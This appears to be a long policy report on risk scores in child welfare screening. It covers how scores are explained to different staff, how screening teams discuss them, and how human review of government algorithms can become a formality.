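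The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. In its 2024 review of the research, the county does not mention the audit but responds to critics in general. It argues that the tool has reduced racial disparities, citing an estimate that the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

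That figure and the audit's 33 and 20 percent can both be right, because the auditors looked at whom the tool labels high risk, while the county compared whom staff investigated before and after they had it. A tool that flags Black households more often can still narrow the gap if staff working without it were even more likely to investigate Black families. The county's comparison is the better guide to whether switching the tool off would help. It does not show that the permanent flags or the household score are justified, since a version without them might have narrowed the gap further.

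Before it launched the tool, the county commissioned an ethical review and held six meetings about the project, three of them open sessions to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU. But a public meeting about whether to use a risk score will rarely cover details such as the age limit in a default, and the county has changed its defaults several times since. The 2024 review describes discussion groups in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others were mostly negative about such tools and asked, among other things, for affected families to have more say. The county could meet part of that request by publishing each proposed change to a threshold, with the number of families it would move into or out of a default, and inviting comments before the change takes effect.

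## Explaining the score to people with different expertise

Families and the public can comment on a threshold only if someone can explain what the score behind it means, and often the agency's own staff cannot. A team that sees a score of 15 cannot tell from the number alone that it means a 14 percent chance of removal, or that it may be for the teenager in the report rather than the baby. Staff also want different explanations depending on how they use the score.

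### Four readers of one number

A caseworker on the screening team has a few minutes to find out whether the score is based on something the team has missed or something it already knows and can discount. She needs the main facts behind the score, in terms caseworkers use, and a quick way to open the records. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), one call screener in Allegheny County asked for "the top three things influencing the score".

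A supervisor has to defend the decision to other people. Investigators in Allegheny complained to one supervisor about high-scoring cases she had sent them against her own judgment. She could not easily explain why she had sent them, because investigators don't see the score. Workers in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) had a similar problem when they had to pass on an AI system's decisions to customers. One said of the customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A supervisor therefore needs reasons she can give in conversation, including to a parent.

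A lawyer compares the explanation with the statute. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) treats explanations of benefit decisions as legal instruments and describes software that tests them against statutory requirements written as formal constraints. In screening, the lawyer mainly needs to know what the score leaves out, since the legal test depends on the allegation. She also needs a saved copy of what the team saw, because the database may have changed by the time anyone challenges the decision.

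A data analyst wants to see every input with its source and date, the model version, and which fields were empty. That much detail would overwhelm the other three, but she is the person best placed to notice that hundreds of families suddenly have zeros in place of their history.

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) recommends separate steps for choosing the evidence, framing it for a particular reader, wording the explanation and checking it. This helps an agency because all four people can work from the same evidence, even if they see different amounts of it. Otherwise, the lawyer and the caseworker may argue from different accounts of the same score.

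### What Colorado screeners asked for

Much of what designers know about explaining these scores began with the Sibyl study. Zytek and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. They divided them into three teams, gave each team seven to nine old reports with risk scores, and asked afterwards how the scores had affected the decisions. They found four difficulties:

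- The teams did not trust the score and tended to set it aside when it conflicted with their intuition.
- They had no method for resolving a disagreement with it. Sometimes they ignored the number, and sometimes they made up a justification for it.
- They found the prediction target unclear. One team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.
- They had ethical worries, chiefly that people would look at the number and stop thinking.

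The researchers then designed five displays. One lists the facts that raised or lowered a particular child's score, with a colored bar showing the size of each effect. A "sandbox" lets the user change up to four facts and see the new score. A third shows the histories of similar past children. The other two describe the model in general. One ranks its inputs by importance, and the other shows what share of past children with a given score left home, along with their typical characteristics.

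Thirteen screeners and 12 data or social scientists who had never done screening tried the displays on seven reports. The researchers had dropped the similar-case display before this test. The screeners called the list of facts helpful in 91.8 percent of their case analyses. They called the display about past children with a given score helpful in 20.5 percent and the sandbox in 16.4 percent, and nobody picked the general ranking.

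These figures measure what screeners liked. The allegations were real, but software had generated the accompanying data, so the cases had no true outcomes that could show whether anyone decided better. The most common reason people gave for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their own view, which is a poor reason to trust it more. In the later Larimer County trial, teams made better decisions with the score even though nobody told them which facts it was based on, so an agency cannot assume that its staff need explanations to benefit from a score. The stronger argument for showing the facts is that staff can then catch wrong ones, as Allegheny's screeners might have done when the tool was using false zeros.

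The scientists reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 percent of cases, compared with 15.6 percent for the screeners. One scientist had no idea what was going on in a report and wrote that they would "completely defer to the model here". The scientists understood statistics best, but presumably relied on the model most because they had no casework knowledge to set against it. In a group with mixed expertise, the member who can explain the score may therefore also be the most likely to overrate it.

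### How a factor contribution is computed

A factor contribution is the effect of one fact about a child on that child's score. Sibyl computes these contributions with SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee based on the Shapley value. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. SHAP treats the facts about the child as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

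Suppose a model uses two facts, that a child is under one year old and that she has been in foster care before. With neither fact, the model gives the average risk, 10 percent. With only the age it gives 15 percent, with only the foster placement 20 percent, and with both 28 percent. The age adds 5 points if it is included first and 8 if it is included second, so its contribution is the average of the two, 6.5 points. The foster placement adds 10 points if it is included first and 13 if it is included second, so its contribution is 11.5 points. The two contributions add up to 18 points, the difference between 10 and 28 percent.

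With n facts, the contribution of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where S runs over every set of the other facts and f(S) is the prediction from the facts in S alone. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) gives the name "local accuracy" to the property that the contributions add up exactly to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. The number of sets doubles with every added fact, so for many models the software has to approximate.

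With a logistic regression like Colorado's, there is a shortcut for calculating how much each fact contributes to the model's weighted sum. If the facts are treated as independent, a fact's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between this child's value and the average value. The table uses invented numbers.

| Fact | Weight | This child | Average referred child | Contribution |
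|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports | 0.1 | 3 | 5 | −0.20 |
| Under one year old (1 = yes) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.72 |
| Past foster placement (1 = yes) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

If an average child's weighted sum is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10 percent, this child's is −1.83, or about 14 percent.

A fact's contribution shows how the model calculated the score, but it is no better a guide to causes than the weights are. When two facts usually occur together, the lasso may keep one and drop the other, so a screen could show a court date as the source of risk that came with a drug charge.

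### When a correct explanation misleads

In the table, three earlier reports lower the child's risk score. *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) gives the same example from the Sibyl project. The database contains only children who have been reported, and if the average child in it has more than three reports, three is a low number. A screener who sees three reports listed as protective may wrongly decide that the model is broken or that the reports are reassuring. Compared with a child who had never been reported, the three reports in the table raise the weighted sum by 0.3. Showing the comparison on the screen can prevent both errors, for example "3 earlier reports (average referred child: 5)".

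Other confusions came from how the developers had coded the data. One screener saw that missing birth dates for two parents counted as protective and could not believe it. The model also stored age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no categories, so one version of a child's age could matter a great deal while another did not. Zytek and colleagues combined such duplicates by adding up their contributions. They also replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings" and cut the default list from more than 400 factors to 10. Because a "positive" contribution sounded like good news, they used the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors".

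The label "protective" is also a problem because caseworkers use the word for something that keeps a child safe, such as a grandmother next door. A below-average number of reports lowers the score but doesn't keep a child safe. "Raises the score" and "lowers the score" are more accurate labels.

The order of the list may matter too. Zytek and colleagues suspect that starting with the facts that lower the score could lead to different decisions from starting with those that raise it, but they did not test this. Putting the two groups side by side, as the screeners already did in their own notes, at least avoids placing one above the other.

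An agency also needs permission to show any of this. Larimer County's agreement with the developers did not allow it, because a list of contributions would reveal which inputs the model uses. A county that wants such a screen should negotiate this permission before it signs a contract.

### Guessing at the score in Allegheny County

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny, where the tool had been in use for about five years. The county had told staff little about the model because it feared they would adjust the data to get the score they wanted, and one screener asked the interviewer how the model worked.

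So staff tried to work out the score for themselves, by rerunning the tool with a relative left out and by placing informal bets on what a score would be. They were right about many things, for instance that earlier reports and younger children raised the score. But they also thought that every extra person on a report raised it, when the number of children had a negative weight. One screener told the researchers that allegations made no difference and then watched a score rise after new allegations were entered. A supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data.

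These beliefs affected decisions. When staff thought a high score came from parents repeatedly reporting each other during a custody dispute, they gave it less weight. That was sensible if they were right about the cause, but they could not check. Secrecy also did not stop people from adjusting the data. One worker knew that the type of allegation affected the score and avoided going "super crazy on allegations" during data entry if the score seemed likely to rise unfairly. The study covers 13 people in one office, but it is hard to see what the county gained by keeping them uninformed.

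In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed 12 of these workers sketches of possible new screens. Eight saw a list of facts the tool had used next to facts it had not, and six of them found it helpful. Reactions to a curve showing the statistical uncertainty around a score were mixed, and some said they would just read off the peak. They preferred a notice explaining what was unusual or missing in a case. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioral health problems whose records were in another county. The score was low, but staff had to screen the report in anyway.

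### Similar cases and what-if questions

The Colorado screeners rejected the similar-case display for live decisions because their profession discourages deciding about one family based on another. Copying past teams' decisions to remove children from similar homes would repeat any mistakes those teams made. County officials thought the display could still help them investigate a strange score afterwards.

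The screeners had a different worry about the sandbox, which was that people might take its answers as advice. If a mother's record of drug treatment adds to the score, deleting it in the sandbox lowers the score, which seems to suggest that she should have avoided treatment. The screeners did think the sandbox could be useful in supervision, when there is time to review both the prediction and the decision. They thought the two general displays would suit training.

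Allegheny's workers were more welcoming. All eight who saw a version with adjustable inputs thought it would help, and six of nine found similar cases at least somewhat useful. The study's title comes from a supervisor who did not. But the workers mostly wanted adjustable inputs so they could correct the score, for example by removing dead relatives or a father's jail term from ten years ago. Some suggested showing the supervisor both the original and adjusted scores, and a supervisor proposed a written reason for each change.

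The two groups disagree less than it appears from the numbers, because correcting a record is different from experimenting with it. Staff should be able to correct a wrong fact, with both scores saved. The jail term is harder because it is true, and the county ought to decide once, for everybody, whether the model should still count it. If each screener could delete old records at will, families would get different scores depending on who answered the phone, and any screener could lower an 18 to a 17 to avoid the high-risk protocol.

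### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a table of contributions into a readable paragraph in seconds. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes a software package that adds such text to SHAP charts for readers without technical training. A preliminary user evaluation in healthcare was encouraging. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) argues for a connected account of why the model made its prediction, rather than a list of contributions put into words. For child protection, the plain list is safer, because a fluent story about a young mother, a past placement and a missed appointment reads like an account of what is happening in the home, which the contributions cannot support.

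The text can also be wrong. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) checked whether models reported the value, direction and rank of each contribution correctly. They almost always got the predicted probability right, but smaller models made mistakes when a contribution went against common expectations. If three earlier reports lower a score, for example, a weak model might write that they raise it. When the main facts were favorable but the result was not, smaller models also described favorable facts as risks. The errors affected some social groups more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mostly handled these cases correctly, and both are now well behind the best models. To guard against errors, *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) has the model revise its text after separate feedback on its faithfulness to the table and its coherence.

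Explaining a prediction does not necessarily help people make better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not make people more accurate. Those who read the neutral version followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of this extra reliance occurred when the AI was wrong.

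Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, report something similar for forecasts of household electricity use. Well-written explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised readers' confidence and made unreliable predictions harder to spot. The presence of text seemed to raise confidence regardless of its content. The readers were language models, so the study is weak evidence about people. Neither study involved caseworkers, who can draw on professional knowledge that online volunteers lack. Still, a screening team needs help noticing when a score is wrong, and on the present evidence a smooth paragraph is more likely to hinder that than help. A fixed template can produce "3 earlier reports (average referred child: 5)" without a language model.

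### One screen and one training session

A screen for the team's live use should contain the following:

- Each child's age and score, with a mark beside the child the caller was worried about. Next to the score, in type of the same size, the screen gives the risk as a frequency: "Of 100 children with this score, about 14 are removed from home within two years." A small figure in a corner, as in Larimer County, is easy to ignore.
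- For the selected child, the three facts that raise the score most and the three that lower it most, side by side. Each is a true statement with the average for comparison and a link to the underlying record. Sibyl's ten facts are too many for a discussion that lasts a minute or two.
- A short list of what the score leaves out, such as the current allegation if the model does not use it, and a warning about missing or unusual data in this case.
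- A button for reporting a wrong fact, which keeps the original score on file next to the corrected one.

The software should save the screen as the team saw it, which the lawyer needs, and the full table of inputs and the model version, which the analyst needs. The sandbox, the similar cases and any generated text belong elsewhere.

The best evidence on training comes from *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023), a randomized online experiment in which novices practiced child maltreatment screening with AI predictions. After quick, low-stakes practice, the novices' disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers, and they drew on details in the case narratives that the model did not have. Resembling experienced workers is a reasonable goal for a new screener, though it doesn't guarantee correct decisions. *Towards a Learner-Centered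 Explainable AI* (2022) describes involving Allegheny's workers in choosing the learning goals and activities, which would also show trainers which mistaken beliefs to start from.

Three hours, the length of Douglas County's session, is enough if most of it goes to practice:

1. For 20 minutes, staff learn what the score predicts and guess the removal rate at scores of 1, 15 and 20 before seeing the answers.
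2. For 40 minutes, they work through the example of the three earlier reports and explain to a partner why a fact that lowers the score may still be a reason for concern. The trainer uses the sandbox here to show that changing an input does not change a family.
3. For 90 minutes, they decide eight to ten closed cases. These include a low score with a clear allegation of sexual abuse, a high score with no legal ground for a visit, and a score based on a wrong record. For each, they name a fact that the score does not reflect. The trainer then reveals what happened to the family, without treating a removal as proof that screening in was correct.
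4. For the last 30 minutes, the agency's lawyer and data analyst, who have done the same exercises, take questions. The analyst writes down any that nobody can answer and replies to everyone within a week. Some of Allegheny's workers gave up sending feedback about the tool because they found the replies unhelpful or dismissive.

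## Running the team discussion

Staff who understand a risk score still have to decide together when to hear it and what to do when they disagree with it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look at how teams handle this. It analyzes transcripts of real screening meetings in Douglas County. The county filmed 52 meetings soon after it introduced the score, and the researchers could transcribe 41 of them. In those meetings, teams discussed 207 reports, spending about 12 minutes on each.

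### How Douglas County's teams treated the score

For a typical report, a team spent three minutes on the family's past contact with the agency and the courts, four and a half on the new report and just under three on discussion. By then it had reached a first assessment. The county had randomly assigned some teams to use the score. These teams looked it up only after making their first assessment, and were told to take it into account in the final decision.

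When the score matched the team's view, team members said so and went on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question such a score, but it can still be wrong. If a fault like Allegheny's erased a family's history, a team already leaning toward closing the report would take the low score as confirmation.

Scores near the middle of the scale frustrated people. One team could not decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation, so they looked up the score, but it was an 8 and did not help them decide. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". But children in Douglas County with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of leaving home within two years, so an 8 was not neutral. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the score from 1 to 20.

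The longest conversations about the score came when it contradicted the team. Caseworkers then looked for reasons why the score might be off, and seldom reopened their own decision. They gave three kinds of reason:

- The score gave too much weight to the past. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents' drug or alcohol use were old and the agency had already investigated them.
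- It overreacted to one fact. When parents with a drinking problem had been sober for two weeks, the team put a high score down to the alcohol.
- It missed the context. Teams defended four decisions to close a report by pointing out that a social worker or a substance abuse counselor was already involved.

Some of these reasons were good. The model did not use the new allegation, and a family that already has a social worker may not need a second visit. Other reasons were guesses about the model. For example, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the Douglas County model did not use criminal records. A team that dismisses a score by attributing it to information the model didn't use is no longer testing its decision against that score.

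Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and in both, people reconsidered a fact they already had. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker went back to the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one member uncomfortable, and the team contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a single investigation.

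Two changes in 207 reports would be a rate of 1 percent, but that understates the score's influence because only some of the reports had a score. The researchers also found no significant relationship between higher scores and more investigations (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04), but the sample was too small to rule one out. At the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, the odds of an investigation would about triple between a score of 1 and a score of 20. Even if there were no relationship, the score could still be useful. Investigation rates in Larimer County also barely rose with the score, yet children came to less harm when teams could see it.

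The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. The county has since updated both the tool and its procedures, so its teams may behave differently now.

### Hearing the score before or after the discussion

Larimer County's teams heard the score earlier, after the allegation but before they began to deliberate. Grimon and Mills compared notes from teams that could see a score with notes from teams that could not. Teams with a score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". These are small differences in notes of uneven quality, and the researchers chose the word lists themselves. Still, they suggest that the score prompted teams to ask who was in the household and what had changed. In Douglas County, people used the score more to check a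 conclusion they had already reached.

The two studies don't show whether teams should hear the score first. Neither county varied the order, and the counties differed in other ways, including how long staff had worked with the tool. The researchers also measured different things. Eiermann and colleagues could count changed decisions because Douglas County's teams stated a decision before hearing the score. Larimer's teams did not, so such a count would have missed even a large influence. A county could find out which order works better by choosing it at random for each report.

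One small experiment, *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026), did vary whether teams discussed a problem before or after seeing an AI's advice. A handful of four-person student teams worked on 19 logic puzzles, and everyone first answered privately. Some teams then discussed the puzzle for a minute, agreed on an answer, saw the advice of a simulated AI system and had another minute to reconsider. The others saw the advice straight after answering privately and then had two minutes to talk. The AI was right on 13 of the 19 puzzles.

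Teams that saw the AI's advice before talking finished with 79 percent correct, compared with 75 percent for teams that talked first. But the teams that saw the advice first had also started out better and had twice as long to discuss it. Teams that talked first were less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes and more likely to reject its correct answers, which fits what happened in Douglas County. Natali and colleagues suspect that a group becomes attached to an answer once it has agreed on one. The study had few teams and used puzzles rather than family cases, so it justifies testing the idea in a screening office but little more.

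### Junior and senior staff

Screening teams include people who learned the job before the score existed and people who have never worked without it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared these two groups in Allegheny County, where screeners handle calls individually. The study covered 28,736 reports on which staff had a real choice, dating from December 2016 to December 2019. Senior screeners had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, while junior screeners had started after it arrived.

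Junior screeners followed the score a little more closely than senior ones did. Among otherwise similar reports, juniors' investigation rate rose by 1.1 percentage points with each extra point on the score, and seniors' by 0.8. Between the lowest and highest scores, that adds up to about 21 percentage points for juniors and 15 for seniors. Seniors investigated more often overall, by about 6 percentage points at a typical score of 13. Supervisors said they sometimes gave harder cases to experienced staff, which might explain part of that gap.

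Temporary staff followed the score no more closely than senior staff did, so inexperience alone does not seem to explain who follows it. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of which children were in danger, so they could not tell whose decisions were better.

They tested De-Arteaga and colleagues' suggestion that Allegheny's screeners coped with scores that were too low because they had learned the job without a score. If that was the reason, junior screeners should have coped worse. On reports without a mandatory flag, senior screeners investigated underscored families 14 percentage points more often than correctly scored families with the same displayed score. For juniors the difference was 15 points. This makes it less likely that the ability will disappear as older staff retire, although the juniors still had senior colleagues around them.

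### What happens when groups get advice from AI

Experiments with volunteers have found nearly the opposite of what happened in Douglas County. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 326 online workers predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Some worked alone, and others in groups of three that had to agree in a chatroom. Everyone saw a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, which was right for only 57 percent of the defendants in the pool.

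Groups were no more accurate than individuals. They followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but were more confident when they overturned a wrong prediction. Their decisions were fairer on one measure, the difference in accuracy between Black and white defendants. Groups whose members weighed race and criminal charges differently relied less on the AI, but this did not make them more accurate or fairer.

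The volunteers had no professional knowledge to check the prediction against, and they saw it before their discussion began. Douglas County's caseworkers had years of training between them and had already agreed on an answer when they saw it. Either difference could explain why the volunteers followed the prediction and the caseworkers mostly ignored it. A county therefore can't assume that a team will correct its members' habits, since a group can also strengthen a habit its members share.

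The chat logs show that the prediction gained its influence because people used it as a starting point for their own views and as a tie-breaker when they disagreed. Ties matter in Larimer County because it requires its teams to be unanimous. Whether the score should settle a tie depends on what the members disagree about. The score is relevant when they disagree about how seriously to take a vague report, because it summarizes the family's history, which bears on that question. It is irrelevant to whether the alleged facts would legally count as neglect.

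Having members judge each report privately before discussing it can keep a team from settling on whatever it hears first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that people who see an AI's advice before deciding struggle to tell good advice from bad, and argues for combining independent judgments from people and machines. A screening team can't count the score as another vote, because the score predicts removal and does not apply the law, but the members can still judge independently of one another. Suppose each of five people would correctly judge 70 percent of reports. If everyone follows whoever speaks first, the team is right 70 percent of the time. If they judge separately and the majority wins, it is right 84 percent of the time. Colleagues who share training and habits will gain less, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

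Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group. According to *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), this encourages discussion, but the arguments can seem insincere and the person making them can lose standing with colleagues. The study therefore gave the role to a language model in groups where some members had more power than others. Chiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tried a similar idea in groups that were also receiving AI advice.

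Dissent does not guarantee better decisions. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), individuals who received conflicting advice from several AI systems could become less willing to follow the majority without becoming more accurate. For a screening team, a human dissenter chosen by rota seems enough. The dissenter is most useful when everybody agrees with each other and with the score, because those were the scores that nobody in Douglas County questioned. When members already disagree, the team should listen to whoever actually holds the minority view.

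### An order for the meeting

In the sequence below, the team hears the score before the discussion, as in Larimer County, and each member also answers privately, as in the puzzle experiment. Nobody has tested this combination in child protection.

1. One member reads out the family's history and another reads the allegation. The others ask only about facts.
2. Each member writes "in" or "out", with the fact that matters most, and passes the slip to the note keeper. In an online meeting, a private message does the same job.
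3. The note keeper reads out each child's score, how many children in 100 with that score leave home within two years, and any warning about missing data.
4. The note keeper reads out the slips without names. The team then discusses the report, with the newest member speaking first and the supervisor last.
5. The team decides, and the note keeper records the reason before anyone opens the next report.

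The slips take about half a minute, so a meeting that covers five reports would run two or three minutes longer.

The note keeper should read the score aloud because the supervisor has too much influence over how others take it. If she says "only a 3," her four junior colleagues know what she thinks. Reading out the frequency with the score also makes it harder to mistake an 8 for even odds. In Douglas County, one person in the room could usually explain what the scores meant. Anyone in that role should answer questions about the score but should not be the first to say what the team should do.

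Reading the slips without names protects a new caseworker who disagrees with her boss, but it also denies her credit for noticing something important. *Voice for the Voiceless*, a study of AI support for people in a minority, found the same trade-off between anonymity and recognition. Junior members' experiences varied with the AI's role, while senior members' stayed much the same. The simplest answer is to let people claim their slips if they want to.

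A county could also save staff time by making the teams smaller, but this may make the score less useful. Larimer's teams usually had four to six members, and on some measures the score narrowed gaps between groups of children more in the larger teams. This is only weak evidence because the county did not set team sizes at random. A team of two would also gain little from private judgments.

The record should contain the count of first judgments, the scores, the decision and a one-sentence reason. "Probably because of the alcohol" is not enough reason to discount a score unless someone has checked that the model uses records of alcohol problems. Colorado's investigators are not supposed to see the score, so the note keeper should store the scores separately from the notes that go to investigators.

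These records would also show how much influence the score has. *Beyond AI advice* takes only the cases where people first disagreed with the advice and counts how often they then accepted it, separately for good and bad advice. A county could similarly take the reports where most of the slips said "out" and a child scored 16 or more, and count how often the team changed its mind. If the team never did in a year, using the score would be a waste of time, and if it always did, the staff would no longer be deciding. Judging whether the changes were right is harder, and the county can do it only by following what happened to the children.

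### A fresh injury and a score of 3

Suppose that on Monday afternoon a school nurse reports three long bruises on the backs of a seven-year-old girl's legs. The girl says her mother's boyfriend hit her with a belt. She is staying with her grandmother and goes home on Tuesday evening. Nobody has reported the family before.

The team meets on Tuesday morning. All five slips are marked "in". Four list the bruises and one lists the girl's own account. The note keeper reads out the score, which is 3, and says that fewer than 5 in 100 children with that score leave home within two years. The note keeper also says that the family has no history and that the model does not use the allegation.

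The newest caseworker asks whether the low score means that the visit can wait. It doesn't, because a belt injury meets the legal definition of abuse whatever the chance of removal, and the team can decide on that basis alone. The bruises also make the low score much less reassuring. Suppose that a score of 3 means a 1 percent chance of removal, and that bruises like these are 20 times as common among children who are later removed as among other reported children. The odds of removal then rise from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a chance of about 17 percent.

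Because everyone agrees that an investigator should go, the team can spend its time deciding when. The team member whose turn it is to dissent argues for waiting until Wednesday, when an investigator who knows the school is free. The others reject this because the girl will be home by then. Someone points out that the boyfriend moved in last month and may not be in the family's records. The caseworker with access to court records looks him up while the others talk.

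The team sends an investigator that day. According to the note, all five members chose this before they saw the score. The nurse saw belt marks and the girl named the boyfriend, and the score uses neither fact.

### A minor complaint and a score of 19

In the next report, a neighbor says that a ten-year-old boy waits alone for the school bus in a dirty jacket. The agency has received 14 earlier reports about the family over nine years, and the boy spent four months in foster care when he was three. Four team members write "out" on their slips because a dirty jacket is not neglect. The fifth writes "in" and gives "14 reports" as the reason. The boy's score is 19.

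The team could make the mistake of investigating because 19 is a frightening number, although the neighbor has not alleged abuse or neglect. It could also make the mistake a Douglas County team made with its own 19, and dismiss the history as being in the past. An experienced caseworker does dismiss it this way, and the supervisor asks for the dates.

Eleven of the reports are more than five years old, from before the mother finished treatment for alcohol addiction. The other three arrived in the last four months. A teacher said that the boy was hungry, a clinic said that he had missed two appointments for his asthma, and an aunt said that he was often alone until late at night. Different teams closed these reports because none was serious enough by itself. Together with the neighbor's call, they suggest that nobody is looking after the boy, which can be neglect.

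Three of the four people who wrote "out" change their minds. The fourth, a senior caseworker, thinks the clinic may have the wrong address for the family. She agrees too once the team decides that the investigator will check the address first. The note reads: "In. One of five before the score, five after. Three reports since spring from a teacher, a clinic and an aunt, all about lack of care." The team leaves the score of 19 out of the reason because the score led them to look at the dates but is not a ground for the visit.

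The same score could have led to the opposite decision. Suppose that the three recent reports had all come from this neighbor, who is in a dispute with the mother over a parking space, and that the school had no concerns about the boy. The model might still have produced a 19, but the team should then close the report, offer the mother voluntary help and write down what it learned about the neighbor. Because the score is high, a manager who was not at the meeting should read that note the same day and call the school to check it.

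## Keeping human review from becoming a formality

The manager who reads the notes on high-scoring reports protects children only if she is willing to question those notes. If she has forty to read before lunch and has never found a mistake in one, she may soon sign them without much thought. The same can happen to anyone who reviews an algorithm's output, even a conscientious person with full authority to change the decision.

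### Why reviewers stop checking

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two kinds of mistake that result from automation bias, or trusting a system too readily. In an omission error, a reviewer fails to act because the system gave no warning. A screening team might make this error by skimming the report on a child who scores 2. In a commission error, a reviewer follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, the team might investigate a family with a score of 19 even though the caller described nothing like abuse or neglect.

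Professional experience gives reviewers limited protection against an AI system's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes one study in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, however experienced they were.

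Human review is difficult partly because of the task itself. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organizations install an automatic system because it does a job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is working. The reviewer's attention also fades if the system is usually right.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research has concentrated on such mental limits and neglected working conditions. In a screening office, four conditions are likely to weaken human review the most. Staff with too many reports accept the score because they have no time to check it. Staff who can't see the records behind the score have nothing to check it against. Fear of blame also encourages agreement, especially under a rule like Allegheny's, where only those who reject the default must give written reasons. And some staff have the power to reject the score,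 but their managers won't let them use it.

### Poland's job centers and Dutch childcare benefits

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. An adviser interviewed each person and entered the answers, which the software scored to propose a group. People in the second group could apply for most programs, while those in the third could get almost nothing. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, 2 percent of the unemployed were in the first group, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

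Advisers had the final say but changed fewer than 4 percent of the proposals. EDPS lists heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of guidance on when to override as reasons. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers could see the answers they had entered but not how many points each one was worth, so they could not tell which answer had put someone in the wrong group. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that job seekers could not easily correct a mistake either, because they had no right of appeal.

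Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the formula advisers were approving relied on unreliable data and that its designers had fitted it to assumptions they made in advance. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify which personal data the system used. The government dropped the system after this ruling, which did not depend on any error that an adviser had caught.

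In the childcare benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch cabinet, the tax authority used a model to score applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for a manual check. According to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, *Xenophobic Machines*, the official received no information about why an application had scored high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

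An official in that position can look for a fault in the file, but cannot judge whether the score was a fair reason to open it. She also knows the system flagged the family as suspicious, so she may look harder for a fault. The authority's rules made this worse by letting officials demand back a whole year's benefit over a small fault, such as parents not paying part of their own contribution. The Dutch privacy regulator (AP) has since consulted on guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), to help organizations work out when a person's involvement could be meaningful.

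### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasize that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches assume people can tell when the algorithm is wrong, and that most people can't.

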